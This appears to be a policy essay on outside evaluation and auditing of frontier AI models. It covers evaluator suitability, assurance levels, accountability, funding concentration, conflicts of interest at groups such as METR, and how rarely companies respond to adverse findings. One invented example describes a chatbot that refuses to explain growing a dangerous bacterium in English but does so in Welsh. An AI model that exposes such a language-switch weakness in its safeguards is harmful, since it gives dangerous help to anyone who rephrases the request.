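Thurnherr and colleagues use nine criteria in a two-step process to identify developers who are both capable and suitable. The main difficulties they discuss include the information and skills a test requires and the conflict of interest when a company assesses its own model. These two difficulties are enough to show how the process might work in two invented examples.

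Building a test of whether a model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus requires virologists, secure premises and some knowledge of where real attackers have failed. An AI company can hire virologists but probably lacks the knowledge about attackers, as does a university group with an ordinary grant. A government with a specialist contractor could have all three, so it is the most capable candidate. It is also more suitable than the company, which would benefit from a lenient test. A grant-funded group could still write the less sensitive questions, as SecureBio did.

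Testing how a chatbot responds to a teenager who hints at self-harm requires clinicians and realistic conversations. OpenAI is clearly capable of this, since it tested Astra on difficult examples from real use and reported higher scores than for GPT-5.6 Sol in all six of its categories for users under 18. But it has an interest in a good result. A national security institute has no special knowledge of this subject, and some people would object to a government deciding what a chatbot may discuss with teenagers. A university or children's charity with a grant seems the best choice, provided the company shares suitably anonymised conversations. Regulators could still use the finished test.

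Secrecy largely explains the difference. The virus test requires information that few people should have, while the chatbot test gets better if many clinicians and parents can examine it.

Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend public tools, accreditation, clear guidelines and help connecting evaluators with companies. Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's accreditation programme are early examples of the first two. Governments could also make introductions, but that would not oblige a developer to hand over a model.

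### Private auditors under public rules

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a larger role for private bodies. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with relevant standards. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would also examine the company as a whole, including how it makes decisions about safety.

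The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The best practice in early 2026, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
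| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Apollo's three days with Astra would count as AAL-1 at most. METR's team inside Anthropic has seen confidential evidence about risks across the company, so its work comes closer to AAL-2.

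The levels would make it harder for a company to present a brief test as a thorough audit. Audit findings would also lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. If OpenAI changed a model's safeguards after an audit, as it apparently did with GPT-5.5, it could no longer rely on the old finding.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and other ways of paying auditors to make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

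They prefer private auditors partly because they do not want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, staff and speed. But they present auditing as a complement to regulation. Auditing needs meaningful standards, strong reasons for companies to comply, clear liability rules and credible oversight of the auditors. Governments are the obvious source of much of this, because private auditors cannot pass liability laws or force developers to accept an audit. In some cases, regulators would also receive the full reports, while the public might get redacted versions.

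Several contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organisations that might gain work from the plan. This is a reason for some caution, though people at these organisations also know better than most what current assessments lack.

Governments would still need their own testers under the proposal. Private auditors would lack classified knowledge about state attackers unless a government shared it. A regulator would also need staff who could recognise a bad audit, which is hard to learn only by reading other people's reports. Someone who has tried to bring out a model's abilities is more likely to notice that an auditor used an easy test or stopped too early. A government institute should therefore keep testing some of the same models as private auditors and occasionally repeat their tests, even if this duplicates work.

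## To whom networks, institutes and companies must answer

A government that relies on private auditors needs a way to deal with bad ones, and the public needs a way to deal with a government institute that tests badly. Both are problems of accountability, which people often confuse with independence or transparency.

### What accountability requires

In 2007 the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a minister, a court or a committee. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

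Suppose a government institute misses a dangerous ability in a model, and a parliamentary committee calls its director to explain. The director is accountable if she has to attend and answer, and a bad answer could have consequences, such as losing her job or part of her budget. Otherwise, the hearing may still inform people, but it does not hold her to account.

Independence concerns who can influence a body's work. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power, data or model access. They add that evaluators need the technical means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so. Transparency means outsiders can see what a body does and why.

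A body can be independent, accountable or transparent without being all three. A foundation with a large endowment, whose trustees choose their own successors, may be independent of every company and government and answer to almost nobody. A company's safety team is accountable to managers who can dismiss it, but not independent of them. A company that publishes an alarming test result and releases the model anyway is transparent, but not accountable for the decision unless someone can penalise it. The US institute answers to the Commerce Department, and informally to a White House office, but outsiders see little of its work because it has stopped publishing its reports on models.

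Companies sometimes use "accountable" more loosely. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions. Because it could not publish everything, it said it would let evaluators see confidential information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. This helps the public judge Anthropic, but neither the evaluators nor their readers can penalize the company if the conclusions are unfavorable. METR has been more modest about its own role, explaining in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

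### Four bodies and the people they answer to

The table applies Bovens's definition to one example of each kind of body.

| | Frontier Model Forum (industry association) | METR (independent evaluator) | Future of Life Institute (civil-society group) | UK AISI (government institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can question it? | Its member companies, and legislators who invite it to testify | Its board and donors, and legislators who invite it to testify | Its board and donors | Ministers and parliamentary committees |
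| Who can replace its leaders? | A board of company representatives | Its board | Its board | The government |
| Who can end its funding? | The members, once their commitments run out | Its donors | Its donors | The government and Parliament |

The Frontier Model Forum is clearly accountable to the companies whose conduct its guidance covers. Its guidance on how to use outside assessors described its own members' practices (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Members could replace the director if they found the guidance too strict, but people harmed by overly lax guidance would have no comparable power.

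METR answers mainly to its board and donors. The donors it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, several pooled funds and UK AISI. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Because it has so many donors, no single one can easily punish it for a finding, but the public has no direct way to question it. State attorneys general supervise American charities, but they look for misused money rather than weak evaluations.

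In August, METR voluntarily disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believed that they had obtained no sensitive information. The disclosure was useful because METR holds companies' secrets, but a less candid evaluator might have kept quiet.

The Future of Life Institute and the companies it grades can embarrass each other, but neither has a duty to answer to the other. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a company survey with 34 questions, almost half of them about whistleblowing. Companies can ignore the survey, and four of the nine did. A company that thinks its grade is unfair can complain, but it cannot make the institute change the grade.

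UK AISI is the most clearly accountable to the public, since its ministers answer to an elected parliament that controls the money. Such accountability does not guarantee a good response. Members of Congress have similar powers over the US institute and have asked about its missing reports, but the reports had still not been restored when the Associated Press covered the matter in November. Congress could go further and make part of the institute's budget depend on publication.

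Some American states are beginning to make private AI evaluators answerable to the state. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues describe the new laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. In September 2026, California passed a law under which a state agency will designate evaluators that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five independent verification organisations.

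Kalkar and colleagues also want an oversight body to check that evaluators still qualify. An evaluator that hid a conflict of interest could then lose its official status as well as its reputation. But California's law does not require developers to use a designated evaluator, so losing the designation may not hurt an evaluator much.

### Who pays for the evaluations

Donors have considerable power over evaluators, so it matters who they are. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Developers had done 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations it mapped internally, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card.

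The same outside evaluators recurred in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplied much of the funding. The researchers found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain. Chance alone would produce some clustering, because if 20 evaluators each picked one of 20 funders at random, about seven funders would on average get no picks and others would get several.

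This concentration affects accountability as well as the choice of hazards to test. If a few funders support most outside evaluators, those funders are best placed to question the evaluators and stop their work. Some funders are governments, but voters have no say over a foundation or a company.

The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so funding could be more or less concentrated than it appears. Two evaluators that seem to have different backers may share an undisclosed one, and an evaluator that seems to depend on one named funder may also have many small donors. A grant that passes through an intermediary can hide the original source, and a list of donors does not show whether a donor owns shares in an AI company.

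The method also misses any evaluation that a developer chose not to cite, because developers write the system cards. A simple count gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a month of testing.

Evaluation reports have been a poor source of information on funding. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving up to two points for each kind of information. The average score for information on how the evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15. Only three reports, all from developers, got a point. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI got none.

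These scores measure what was in each report, so an evaluator that listed its donors on its website could still get zero. Disclosure has improved since then. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 included a section on its process and possible conflicts. But a reader of an older report would often have had to search elsewhere to learn who paid for it.

### Are the evaluators too close to the companies?

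In September 2026 this became a political dispute. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing safety groups were too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics had also singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its donors have funded much of the work on AI safety.

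Curi gave two examples. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR said it did not take funding from frontier laboratories, and a spokesperson said Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials said the research community had always been small and that former company staff were well suited to evaluating models.

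Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, was much harsher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that bank supervisors work for a government with legal powers, whereas Anthropic can send METR away. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands.

Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argued that free use of models is a form of payment, since use of models is the main thing the companies sell.

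The argument about donors is weaker. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded the organisation that METR split off from, and later a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspected that Coefficient Giving had intended the RAND money for METR, but conceded that this was impossible to prove.

METR's stated policy addresses some of the criticism about money. Under it, METR refuses donations made by or at the direction of frontier company employees, and promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. But METR still depends on companies for access and free use of their models, and refusing donations doesn't remove conflicts that come from friendships, marriages or hopes of a future job.

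METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a sensible test, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after learning the full details (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). Bak-Coleman thinks the whole field may fail this test. He argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations share a pool of donors and former company staff. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities behind groups that monitored those companies.

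In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman turns to the Forum's AEF-1 standard, which has a checklist for conflicts of interest. It asks whether anyone working on an evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor, so it can miss several other ties:

- One evaluator on METR's pre-IPO assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer to the question on simultaneous employment was still "No".
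- An economist left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. His former job does not appear in the report's checklist.
- Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose a stake that Anthropic still held, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

METR deserves some credit in the first example, because Bak-Coleman relies on METR's own disclosures about the job talks. The checklist is still too narrow. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Two American heart associations let experts with ties to a competitor join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. The Forum could adopt both rules fairly easily.

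None of the critics has shown that a personal tie changed a finding. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report and later wrote that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that METR simply protects its friends. A subtler bias is harder to rule out because it could affect which questions evaluators think to ask.

Companies can also influence evaluators without personal ties. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR disclosed that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. It stood by its conclusions, but a reader choosing between the companies' products would have found such comparisons useful.

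Replacing the people would not necessarily solve this. A consulting firm may have few links to effective altruism but want more work from the developer. It would be better to use several evaluators with different ties, and to keep people from assessing companies where they recently worked or may soon work.

### Should evaluators campaign for mandatory evaluations?

Anton Leicht anticipated some of these problems in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 model was new. He argues that the same donors often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for evaluations, so the policy groups are in effect asking the state to create work for their sister organisations. Even if everyone involved is sincere, opponents can easily present the campaign as self-interested and use this to discredit the evaluations.

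Leicht proposes separating the work of doing good evaluations from the work of making others commission them. Evaluators would be more strictly commercial and less driven by a mission. Government institutes and civil-society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and decide what they should test. Leicht recognises that profit also causes problems. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, was involved both in drafting a California safety bill and in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluator. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it.

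Later events have supported his diagnosis. When staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio joined September's call for embedded evaluators, they were supporting a policy that would increase demand for their employers' work. They may well have been right about the policy, but a sceptical official could reasonably discount their advice.

The commercial remedy is less convincing, because a for-profit evaluator would be free of campaigners but would depend on the few companies it tests, which is probably worse. Leicht's plan avoids this only if governments or civil-society groups have enough money to be the main customers, and the US institute's small budget would not pay for much.

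Evaluators also have knowledge that lawmakers need. A senator drafting a rule on access has good reason to ask METR what an investigation requires, which METR's president explained in his testimony on agent incidents. If evaluators stayed out of policy entirely, they would leave this subject to the companies' lobbyists. They could give evidence about what tests can show and what access evaluators need, disclose any work a proposal would bring them, and leave the campaigning to others.

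How evaluators are paid may matter more than their tax status. METR takes no money from AI companies, while Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, all developers would pay into one account and someone else would choose the evaluator. An evaluator could then write a harsh report without losing its next contract, and the arrangement would work for both commercial and charitable evaluators.

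### Do the companies answer to anyone?

Companies answer to their boards and investors, who may care more about growth than safety. In the EU, they also answer to the AI Office, which can demand an explanation, judge it and impose a fine. This is accountability in Bovens's full sense, though the Office has not yet fined a frontier developer.

American law is patchier. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers' catastrophic risk assessments.

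The White House has mostly left the matter to the companies. One official told Curi that if the companies thought the situation so dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". Henry Papadatos, executive director of SaferAI, welcomed the companies' voluntary efforts but thought goodwill was not enough.

Vague promises make accountability harder even where a forum exists. Stelling and colleagues gave companies' safety frameworks scores ranging from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The frameworks were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards for a dangerous model, for example, can call almost any safeguard appropriate. A framework combining the best practices already in use at different companies would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could be much more precise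 without inventing new practices.

### What happened after evaluators found a hazard

In the Belfer Center study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues investigated whether companies and governments act on outsiders' findings. The study covers reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

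| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0 per cent) |
| Of the 211 adverse findings, those with documented uptake in policy | 40 |
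| Cases of policy uptake that involved binding action | 1 |

Casper and colleagues counted a finding as adverse if it was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard according to developers' own public safety frameworks. This standard is fair because it judges companies by rules they had accepted. The researchers also set the criteria for significant risk in advance, so they could not adjust them to get a more striking result.

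The rule for company responses required the company to publicly document a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

In an invented example, an evaluator reports that a chatbot refuses to explain in English how to grow a dangerous bacterium but will do so in Welsh. For its reply to count as a response, the company would have to write that it had changed its Welsh safeguards because of the report, and the change would have to be proportionate to the danger. A statement that the company takes biosecurity seriously would not count, because it contains no specific mitigation. An announcement of better safeguards in 40 languages would not count either if it did not mention the evaluator's finding.

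The 86 per cent figure is therefore not the share of hazards that companies ignored. The company in the example might have fixed the problem within a day without crediting anyone. Companies may also keep a fix quiet so that attackers don't learn how it works, or retrain a whole model and happen to remove several weaknesses at once. OpenAI has said it addressed gaps that outside assessors found in its methods, but companies don't always describe such exchanges in enough detail to match a specific change to a finding.

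The result would be reassuring only if unrecorded fixes were very common. Even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 hazards, 77 significant ones would still have had no adequate response. Some of the 25 counted responses may also have failed, since a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

A company that fixes a problem in its model without explaining what it did is only partly accountable. The model may be safer, but nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix was enough. The evaluator may also waste time testing for a problem that no longer exists, and other companies with the same weakness learn nothing from the fix.

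Governments did not respond much more visibly than companies. They or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 per cent. This figure can't be compared directly with the company figure, because it includes the 32 adverse findings that did not meet the criteria for significant risk. Only one action was binding, which suggests that evaluators' findings have sometimes informed policy but have almost never compelled companies to act.

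The headline figures combine government and non-governmental evaluators, so they do not show whether companies respond more readily to one than the other. A company might take a government institute more seriously because it could face regulation later. But institutes often report problems privately before release, and any fixes may never become public. A university group that publishes first may get a public reply because its findings have already embarrassed the company.

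A simple comparison of response rates could therefore make governments look less effective than they are. A fair comparison would match findings by severity, company and stage of release, and would include fixes that companies disclosed confidentially. Government institutes could help by publishing how many serious problems they reported each year and how many the companies fixed, without revealing dangerous details.

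Leicht also warned that if companies keep releasing models after alarming findings and no disaster follows, people may learn to ignore such findings, including a later one that is truly urgent. He suggested that evaluations lead to clear recommendations, ranging from no release to release without limits. He allowed that a neutral body could make these decisions, since evaluators might not want to. A recommendation would also make it easier to tell whether a company had acted on the findings.

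Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent. The rules for the US National Transportation Safety Board are a fairly modest model. The board investigates accidents and can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but when it addresses one to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days.

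A similar rule for AI companies would require them to answer each significant finding by a deadline and say what they changed or why they changed nothing. They could send dangerous details to a regulator in confidence and publish the rest. The rule would need a penalty for failing to reply, and the original evaluator should get enough access to check whether any fix works.
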